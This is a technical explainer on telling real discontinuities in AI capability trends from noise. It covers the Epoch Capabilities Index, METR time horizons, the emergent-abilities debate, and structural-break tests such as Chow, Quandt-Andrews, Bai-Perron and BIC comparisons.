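# Telling genuine discontinuities in AI capability from noise and hype

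## What a discontinuity is and what can be mistaken for one

In the study of AI progress, a discontinuity is a departure from the earlier trend that is too large to be noise. It may be a level jump, which is a one-time rise after which progress continues at the old rate, or a slope change (also called an acceleration), which is a lasting change in the rate. In a forecast, a level jump puts later models ahead of the old trend by a fixed amount of time, while an upward slope change puts them further ahead as time passes. Researchers look for discontinuities in scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and in figures for usage, revenue and productivity.

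It can be hard to tell whether a record score marks a discontinuity, as a case from November 2026 shows. On 9 November the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored it at 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. Epoch AI had earlier fitted a straight line to the scores of the record-setting models since September 2024. The line rose by 14 points a year and would have reached about 168 by mid-November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the new score notable and above trend, but "just one data point".

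AI may contribute a good deal to each new model while the overall pace of progress stays the same, for instance because other sources of progress have become harder to exploit. Two statements from Google DeepMind could therefore both be true. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. The next month the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors) as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

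### Level jumps, slope changes and smooth curves

Let y be a model's score and t its release date in years. One equation covers both kinds of break:

y = a + bt + δ·1(t ≥ τ) + γ(t − τ)·1(t ≥ τ) + ε

Here a is the score at the start of the series, and b is the number of points gained per year before the trend changes. The switch 1(t ≥ τ) equals 0 before the date τ and 1 from then on. The δ term is the level jump, which takes full effect at τ and stays constant. The γ term is the slope change, which adds nothing at τ but grows steadily afterwards, so that progress becomes b + γ points a year. The slope ratio, (b + γ)/b, compares the new rate with the old one. The noise term, ε, is whatever moves a single score off the line. Statisticians call a change in the parameters of a series a structural break, and τ, the date at which the fitted trend changes, is the breakpoint.

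Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above the line. A lucky score (ε = 6) would produce that, and so would a level jump of 6 points. So would a doubling of the rate from 14 to 28 points a year, if it began in June 2026. These possibilities separate only later, in the scores one would expect of new frontier models:

| What happened | November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (ε = 6) | 174 | 175 | 182 |
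| Level jump (δ = 6) | 174 | 181 | 188 |
| Slope change since June 2026 (γ = 14) | 174 | 188 | 202 |

Individual scores scatter by several points, so with only one model in May, it could still be hard to tell a level jump from chance. A doubled rate of improvement would be much easier to see.

A series can also speed up without any break. Adding a term ct² to a straight line makes the yearly gain grow a little each year, with no sudden change. If the yearly scores are 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, an analyst who joins two straight lines at the middle value gets 3 points a year before it and 9 after. The slope appears to triple there, although the series has no break. Epoch AI ran into this problem in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models (which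 work through a problem at length before they answer) and one for the rest. But several smoothly accelerating curves also fit well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

If the two-line fit is right, the level jumped and the slope changed at the same time. In Epoch AI's later figures, the line for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6 and rising by 6 points a year when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The line for reasoning models started at 137.3 and rose by 14 points a year. The level jump δ was therefore about 4.7 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate, and the slope ratio was a little above 2.

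Leaving δ out of the equation can distort the estimated date of the breakpoint. In a previous analysis, Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, which rules out a level jump. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The requirement may have caused this early date, because the two later lines cross in about February 2024 when extended backwards.

Jumps and changes in growth rate often coincide in older technologies as well. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found fairly sharp changes in growth rate in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

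### Measuring a jump in years of progress

A gain of 6 points means little to anyone who does not know the index. AI Impacts (2019), a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden advances, therefore stated the size of a jump in years of progress:

size = (gain since the last record ÷ past yearly rate) − years since the last record

Suppose a record rises from 100 to 140 over twenty years, or 2 points a year, and someone reaches 170 two years later. At the old rate, that 30-point gain would have taken fifteen years. It took two, so the size of the jump is thirteen years. If the record had instead reached 170 after fifteen years without any improvement, the size would be zero, because the formula does not count a sudden gain that only returns the record to its old trend.

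AI Impacts calculated the past rate of progress using only the first and last points of the current trend. It called a jump "substantial" if it equalled at least ten years of progress at that rate, and "large" if it equalled at least a hundred. A researcher also judged whether each jump departed clearly from an established trend, and only those that did counted as "robust". A sparse or erratic series can produce an unsurprising jump equal to decades of progress.

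The size of a jump measured this way depends heavily on the past rate of progress. On a trend of 10 points a year, the same 30-point gain after two years is a jump of one year, not thirteen. AI scores rise quickly, so their jumps are small when measured in years. The 6 points between Fable 5.2 and the trend line amount to about five months. That is far below AI Impacts' thresholds, which suit trends that run for decades or centuries. Five months is still a long lead on a measure where a new record came every seven or eight weeks between September 2024 and June 2026.

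### The choice of metric and scale

If the longest task an AI system can complete doubles every year, it might grow from 1 minute to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64. On a linear scale, the last year looks like a break because it adds 32 minutes, more than the previous five years together. The formula above gives a jump of about four years against a straight-line trend. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is a step of the same height, and the jump is zero because the last year continued the same exponential growth.

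A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Analysts normally plot its logarithm, so a "break" in the chart means a change in the doubling time.

The size of a discontinuity can depend greatly on the assumed shape of the trend. The nineteenth-century steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes are assumed to grow linearly or exponentially. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that approaches infinity at a finite date, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

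The ECI has no natural unit. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uses a statistical model to space the other scores. Stretching the top of the scale would turn the straight-line trend of the past two years into a curve without changing any rankings.

Results for the same model can also differ between tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind the older Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Artificial Analysis, another organisation that tests models, gave the two the same overall score of 53. The success rate chosen as the threshold also matters. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the time-horizon trend at 50% success, though well within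 the margin of error, and about on the trend at 80%. Anyone claiming a discontinuity therefore has to specify the metric and scale before others can check the claim.

### Rival explanations

Once the metric and scale are fixed, the most ordinary explanation for a high score is measurement noise. Claude Fable 5 took the ECI record in June 2026 with 162.5, against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the true order could easily be the reverse. Luck is especially likely to affect records, because a favourable error helps a model qualify for the frontier series, the sequence of models that each beat every earlier model on a given measure.

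The noise also seems to be growing among the top models. The interval is less than 3 points wide for OpenAI's o1, a record-setter of December 2024, and more than 6 for Fable 5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in the title of their November study from METR, the evaluation group that measures time horizons. They write that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and "are getting harder to ...".

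The test may also have changed. Epoch switched to a new statistical method for the ECI at about the time Fable 5.2 appeared. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores moved by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, too little to explain a 6-point gap. But scores can also shift for other reasons, such as new benchmark results. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in the November newsletter, a difference half as large as the 6-point gap. A fair comparison between a new score and an old trend line therefore requires rescoring the old models in the same way.

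When one developer catches up with its rivals, its jump can look like a break in the whole field. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in late May 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 twelve days later. Customers who used only Anthropic's models saw about four months of progress in under two weeks. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.7 in April, so the frontier rose by less than 1 point in 47 days, compared with the nearly 2 points expected from the trend. Fable 5 was Anthropic's first of the 13 records in Epoch's reasoning series; OpenAI had set ten and Google DeepMind two.

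Sometimes a developer sets a record by paying for a single training run much larger than usual. The score is real, but if nobody can afford another run on that scale, progress may stall until the old trend catches up. The ship *Great Eastern* followed roughly this course. Its owners ran it at a loss, and Grace found that, by many measures, no one built a larger ship for about forty years. To check for this in AI models, one can plot scores against training compute as well as date. If a model's score is high for its date but ordinary for its compute, the cause is probably a bigger budget rather than a better method.

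Finally, publicity can make progress seem fast even when no score is unusual. Companies choose what to announce and when, and their executives have reasons to describe progress as fast. More frequent releases can also affect the data. Suppose a lab's internal capability rises by a steady 10 points a year. If the lab releases one model a year, its best public model trails its internal capability by an average of six months, or 5 points. With monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a month, or 0.4 points. Switching to monthly releases therefore raises the best public score by more than 4 points on average, even though internal progress is no faster. To check for this effect, Epoch AI repeated its April analysis with scores interpolated between releases, and its broad conclusions held.

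### False positives, missed breaks and detection delay

A test for discontinuities can report a break that didn't happen (a false positive) or miss a real one. In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record ran from about 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 landed almost exactly on its upper edge. Even if the trend continues unchanged, about one new record in twenty should land above such an interval. Epoch's reasoning series has 13 records, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is close to even.

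A wider interval would reduce the false positive rate but miss more real breaks. Breaks are also easy to miss in a short series. In Epoch AI's April analysis, the only measure that showed no acceleration was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on such tasks may really have continued at its old pace, because developers had not focused their training on them. But the series included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break.

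Even when a test catches a real break, there is a detection delay, the time between the break and the first reliable signal of it. If the rate of progress on the ECI had doubled in June 2026, a typical new record would have stayed inside Epoch's interval for about five months. If the rate had risen by half, the delay would exceed a year, assuming that the interval keeps widening at its present pace. Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 using data that ran to December 2025, some twenty months later, although an earlier check might have found it sooner. Even with those data, the 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

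Discontinuities are easier to identify in hindsight, when the analyst has data from both sides of the suspected break and can test which date fits best. In real time, there may be only one model after the break, and the analyst must decide again after every release, with a new chance of a false alarm each time. The estimated trend also changes as new data arrive. AI Impacts reassessed its best guess of the trend at each data point, and observed that an apparently steeper slope can look like noise around a flatter one after a few slow years. New data can also make the estimated trend steeper. If Epoch's line were refitted to include GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, it would be steeper, and a score of 174 in November 2026 would look less surprising.

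## How benchmark scores become a trend line

To draw a trend line, analysts need one number per model that keeps its meaning for years, which a raw benchmark score rarely does. Epoch AI therefore converts test results into the ECI, and METR converts them into the time horizon. The assumptions behind each conversion can create or hide a break in the trend.

### Why steady progress can look like a jump

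Scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve. The first models tested get almost nothing right, later ones improve quickly, and then scores flatten out near 100%. In this last stage, called saturation, the benchmark no longer separates models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from each end of the curve. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. The far stronger o1 and o3 would probably both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

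Ho and colleagues describe the curve with one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is high, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most questions to passing most.

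On a benchmark with α = 1 and D = 0, models with capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 score 50%, 73% and 88%. Equal steps in capability add 23 percentage points, then 15, and a third would add only 7, so someone who saw only the scores might conclude that progress was slowing. At lower capabilities, they might conclude that it was accelerating, because capabilities of −3, −2 and −1 give 5%, 12% and 27%, and the second gain is about twice the first. With α = 3, capabilities of −1, 0 and 1 give 5%, 50% and 95%, so two steps of the same size cover almost the whole range of scores.

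An analyst can undo the curve by converting scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), but this works badly near 0% and 100%. On a 200-question test with α = 1, two extra right answers raise the estimated capability of a model at 50% by 0.04 units and that of a model at 98% by 0.7. Faulty answer keys on two questions could shift the estimate for the model at 98% by the same amount.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

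The best-known argument about jumps in AI depends on this choice of scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected examples of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, were almost useless at few-digit arithmetic, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If such jumps are real, nobody can forecast what a large model will do by testing small ones.

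Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the metric often creates the jump. Suppose a five-digit answer earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, earns credit with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the score goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of symbols that must change to correct each answer, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit.

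Some jumps still appear when researchers use smoother metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test results against loss (a model's error in predicting the next piece of text) rather than model size. On several tests, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold. On multiple-choice tests, the threshold remained even when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigned to the right option.

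Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered a third explanation in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models many times on artificial tasks, changing only the random starting point. Some runs learned the skill and others did not, and the proportion that succeeded changed gradually with model size. A researcher who trains only one model at each size, as developers of very large models must, could therefore see a sudden break even though the chance of success had changed gradually.

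A jump on an all-or-nothing metric can still matter in practice, since an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong. But if the jump disappears when answers get partial credit, forecasters could have predicted it from the partial scores, and it is poor evidence that the underlying rate of progress changed.

### How the ECI joins many benchmarks

Since each benchmark is informative for only part of the range, Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to many at once. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that a complete table would have held. The gaps are tolerable because two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. To keep enough of this overlap, the researchers dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

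A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force the results into a straight line over time. The results were still roughly straight, with frontier capability rising by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

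Doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every C and D. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch built the ECI on the same approach, with larger numbers for readability.

The equation also treats capability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They made this assumption for simplicity, and the equation predicts most scores fairly well, but the exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If Epoch added a dozen coding benchmarks, Claude models would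 probably rise on the index without having changed.

The newest models' capabilities are the hardest to estimate. These models have saturated the old benchmarks, so their estimates depend heavily on recent ones that few models have done well on. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. An analyst looking for a break at the end of the trend line is therefore relying on the least certain estimates.

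### How METR fits a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) measures tasks in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. METR hires professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

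In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the fitted curve as

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is almost the same as Epoch's equation, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by how long people take to do the task, while Epoch infers it from the scores.

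A model with h = 8 hours and β = 1 succeeds on half of eight-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 94% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β were 0.5, the 80% horizon would shrink to 30 minutes while the 50% horizon stayed at eight hours.

A model can consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks near its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of estimates, gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. These times are how long the tasks would take someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who knows the code would often need much less time.

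METR uses a logarithmic scale partly because horizons have grown roughly exponentially. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. A logarithmic scale also suits the uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in each direction rather than a fixed number of hours.

Another advantage of the scale for anyone looking for breaks is that if every human time is too long by the same factor, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them up or down by a factor of 2.3. The slope could still be distorted if METR gave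 the harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. The data to check this were not available.

Equal distances on the chart may also represent unequal gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve to relate how long a task takes humans to how hard it is for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving model would cross the flat stretch quickly and seem to leap ahead.

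### When the tasks run out

Time horizons become unreliable as models approach the longest tasks in the suite. METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours. When METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the suite being nearly saturated. She adds that long tasks are few and that their human completion times are more often guesses than those of shorter tasks.

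METR's March note shows how odd the results can become near this limit. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks. When METR counted all of the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. In another check, removing the publicly available tasks cut the 12-hour estimate by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from the five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, so whether Opus 4.6 was far above the trend depended on a handful of tasks.

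In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, which amounts to nearly eleven months of progress if horizons double every four months. An interval that wide could hide a sizeable level jump or a temporary slowdown.

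Adding longer tasks lets a suite measure more capable models, but it also changes the estimates for models already tested. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio between GPT-5's horizon and GPT-4's therefore more than doubled, though neither model had changed.

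METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added open-ended work that requires judgement and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. The details here come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker on judgement than on coding.

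These additions bring back older problems. In METR's March analysis, only about 80% of researchers' estimates of task length fell within a factor of four of the true value, and the longest tasks are the hardest to time with real people. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the roughly linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time may not hold for longer tasks. A test that every model fails distinguishes between them no better than a saturated one. Given the S-shaped curve, scores should rise quickly once models start to design useful evaluations, even if their judgement has been improving steadily.

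### The objection that capability has no natural unit

The claim that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal amounts of capability. Critics of these measures argue that no such scale exists. The ECI spaces models using a logistic function, but other S-shaped curves could fit the same scores and space the models differently. Time horizons are measured in hours, but those hours measure human effort. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about twelve, would be larger than all the progress in AI before Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids that conclusion, but it is also a choice of scale.

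The same models can show steady progress on one scale and exponential growth on another. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon well, explaining 85% of the variation. By their conversion, a year's gain of 0.55 units in capability score multiplies the time horizon by 7.6.

The objection is stronger when the two measures appear to confirm each other. Both bend upwards in 2024, but they are not fully independent evidence of an acceleration, because they use nearly the same equation and both join older, easier tests to newer, harder ones. METR's suite combines 66 very short software tasks with 157 mostly longer ones from a collection called HCAST. The ECI gained many reasoning, mathematics and coding benchmarks at about the time models began to specialise in such work. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, and the fitted curves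 do not fully correct for that, steady progress would appear to speed up on both measures as models moved from the old tests to the new.

Besides time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from its pattern of successes, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's originals, so the shape of METR's chart does not depend on treating each tenfold increase in human time as an equal step in difficulty. But their method gives every task the same slope, so it cannot rule out a distortion where the short and long tasks meet.

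A flaw in the measurement scale and a real break in capability should affect developers' trend lines differently. If the scale is flawed at a particular score, each developer's series should bend when its models reach that score, whether in 2024 or two years later. If a change in training methods caused the break, each series should bend when its developer adopts the method, whatever its models score at the time. Comparing leading and trailing developers can separate the two explanations, unless they all adopted the method at the same score.

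The capability scale has no natural unit. Smoothly rescaling it can change the ratio of the slopes before and after a bend, but it can't put a sharp corner into a straight line. We can therefore test the claim that the trend bent in 2024 more reliably than the claim that progress became exactly twice as fast.

### Changed set-ups, extra computing and training towards the test

Even on a sound scale, a score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the model. Models take agentic tests through a scaffold, the software that gives them tools and manages each step. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small separate set of tasks. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but some of an apparent gain may come from the scaffold. Running an older model in the new scaffold would show how much. The ECI's data have a similar weakness, because Ho and colleagues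 combined Epoch's own consistent tests with outside results that used varying set-ups.

More computing at answer time can have the same effect. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI, reported that the same preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Repeated attempts can also raise scores, if something can pick out the right answer. A model with a 30% chance on each of five independent tries would succeed at least once 83% of the time. In practice the tries are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks all succeeded or all failed. Gains from extra computing are real for anyone willing to pay for it, but a chart that mixes cheap and expensive runs can show a jump even when the model hasn't changed.

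Developers can also train towards a test without having seen its answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had few tasks in some time ranges, and that most of the six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range were cybersecurity contests. Practice on such contests could have lengthened a model's measured horizon without much general improvement. Opus 4.6's estimate fell when public tasks were excluded, which raised a related suspicion that Anthropic had trained on them. Anthropic told METR it had not, and METR noted that the model was also unusually good at other optimisation problems, so the high scores seemed legitimate.

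Training of this kind often improves real skills, so the resulting jump is genuine but narrow. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures on which it found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and both suit reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) because computers can check the answers. A faster trend in these fields does not show that models are also improving faster at work that is harder to check.

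## Testing a past series for a break

Two lines always fit a series at least as well as one, because the analyst can give both the same height and slope. A test for a break therefore compares the improvement in fit from the second line with the improvement expected from noise alone.

### A break at a known date

Suppose eight models come out at equal intervals and score 100, 104, 109, 112, 117, 125, 132 and 141. An analyst has a reason other than the scores to suspect a change after the fourth model, perhaps because every later model used a new training method. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, checks for such a change in three steps.

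The analyst first fits one straight line to all eight scores by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. This line rises by 5.7 points per model, and its squared errors add up to 38.6. The scores lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as they would if progress had been slow and then fast.

Next, the analyst fits one line to the first four scores and another to the last four. The lines rise by 4.1 and 7.9 points per model, a slope ratio of 1.9, and their squared errors total only 1.4.

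The last step is to compare the two results:

F = [(38.6 − 1.4) ÷ 2] ÷ [1.4 ÷ 4] ≈ 53

The first bracket is the fall in squared error divided by two, the number of extra coefficients (a second intercept and a second slope). The second bracket is the remaining squared error divided by the number of scores (eight) minus the number of coefficients (four). If a single line described the whole series, and the errors were independent and normally distributed with the same variance throughout, F would exceed 6.94 only 5% of the time. It would reach 53 in about one series in 760.

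Even when the date is chosen without looking at the series, a high F does not show that the break coincided with the event, since a change some months earlier or later can also produce a high F. It helps to run the same test on dates without events. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) looked for breaks in the relation between AI innovations and the public response to them during 2022. For each month, it compared a single fit to the surrounding two years with separate fits to the periods before and after that month. Four of the twelve months contained milestones, including the launch of ChatGPT. The best split was in February, which had no milestone, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked eleventh.

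### A date chosen from the data

More often, someone plots the scores, notices a bend and tests for a break there. An F of 6.94 is then too easy to reach, because the analyst has in effect tried several dates and kept the best. The economist Richard Quandt proposed explicitly calculating F at every possible date and taking the largest. According to Mikusheva's lecture notes at MIT, econometricians knew of this statistic long before anyone worked out how it behaves in large samples. Andrews (1993) did so in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*.

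If each line in the example needs at least three models, the break can come after the third, fourth or fifth model, which gives F values of 15, 53 and 51 respectively. To correct for testing three dates, we can divide the 5% chance of a false positive among them. This correction is safe but slightly strict, and it raises the critical value from 6.94 to 13.5. The highest F value, 53, is still well above that, but the date of the break is uncertain because a break after the fifth model fits almost as well as one after the fourth.

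Andrews (2003) published a corrected table of critical values for long series. With two coefficients and a search over the middle 70% of the series, the 5% critical value for F is 5.86, nearly double the 3.00 for a date fixed in advance. With only eight models, the critical value is 6.94 even without a search, so the large-sample table is far too lenient for a series this short.

The table has another weakness when applied to trends. In the lectures *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) notes that Andrews's result requires explanatory variables whose distribution stays the same over time. Release dates don't meet this requirement because they only increase. Hansen also warns that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples. In an example with US GDP, the table gave a p-value of 0.008, while a simulation that allowed for these problems gave 0.106.

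In such a simulation, called a bootstrap, the analyst creates thousands of artificial series without a break, for instance by adding reshuffled errors to the single fitted line, and runs the full search on each one. The p-value is the proportion of artificial series whose largest F is at least as high as that of the real series.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, applied this method to a benchmark of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, compares the computing time that a human expert and a model need to reach the same score. For 17 models, the largest F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand artificial series had an F that large. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months after it.

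Jaffe and Sherburn got a different answer from the same experiments when they measured the quality of the final result and ignored the computing time. The largest F was 7.2, again at GPT-5.2. That would give a p-value of about 0.008 if the date had been fixed in advance, and it exceeds Andrews's critical value of 5.86. But the bootstrap p-value was 0.12, so they kept a single trend. The two results are compatible because scores usually level off during a long run, so a model that ends only slightly ahead of its rival may have passed the rival's final score many hours earlier.

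### More than one break

If a series may have several breaks at unknown dates, the analyst could try every combination of dates and keep the one with the smallest total squared error, but there are soon too many combinations to try. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) solves this problem with dynamic programming, which builds the best division of a long series from the best divisions of shorter stretches of it.

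A computer fits a line to every run of consecutive models and stores each line's squared error. A series of eight models has only 36 such runs. To divide the series into three segments, the computer tries each possible start for the last segment. For each start, it adds the last segment's error to the smallest error already found for splitting the earlier models into two segments. It then chooses the start with the lowest total. The number of fits grows with the square of the series length, regardless of the number of breaks.

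Every additional break reduces the squared error, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Hansen describes a sequential method in which the analyst tests for a single break, splits the series there, tests each part, and continues until no part has a significant break. This works because searching for one break in a long series that has two will usually find one of them. The method is hard to use on short series. If each segment needs at least three models, two breaks require nine models, one more than the example has.

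Estima, which makes econometrics software, points out that the method cannot require the two lines to meet where the slope changes. It either lets both the intercept and the slope change or holds the slope fixed and lets the level jump. This doesn't matter in the example, because the two separately fitted lines happen to cross between the fourth and fifth models. In a noisier series, the method could fit a jump that never happened.

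### Comparing different curves

The Chow test compares one line with two, but progress may have followed a smooth curve instead. Information criteria can compare any set of curves by adding a penalty for complexity to a measure of error. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

BIC = n ln(SSE/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of models, SSE is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of fitted coefficients, including the break date. With eight models, each coefficient adds about 2.1 to the total, so including it is justified only if it reduces the error enough to offset that increase.

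| Curve | Squared error | BIC | Typical error in forecasting models 7 and 8 from the first six | Forecast for model 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 38.6 | 16.7 | 6.6 | 160 |
| Parabola | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 183 |
| Two lines | 1.4 | −3.5 | 2.6 | 172 |

On the BIC, the single line scores clearly worse than the other two fits, and the two lines score better than the parabola. But the parabola scores best on another standard criterion, Akaike's with a correction for small samples, which penalises extra coefficients much more heavily in so short a series. With eight models, the choice between a sharp break and a smooth curve can depend on which penalty the analyst uses.

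The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* used the BIC to compare one line with two on METR's time horizons, and two lines scored better. The author then repeated the fit thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. Half of the break dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. A commenter objected that the BIC's penalty was somewhat arbitrary and suggested starting with explicit odds, such as four to one in favour of a single line, and updating them on the data.

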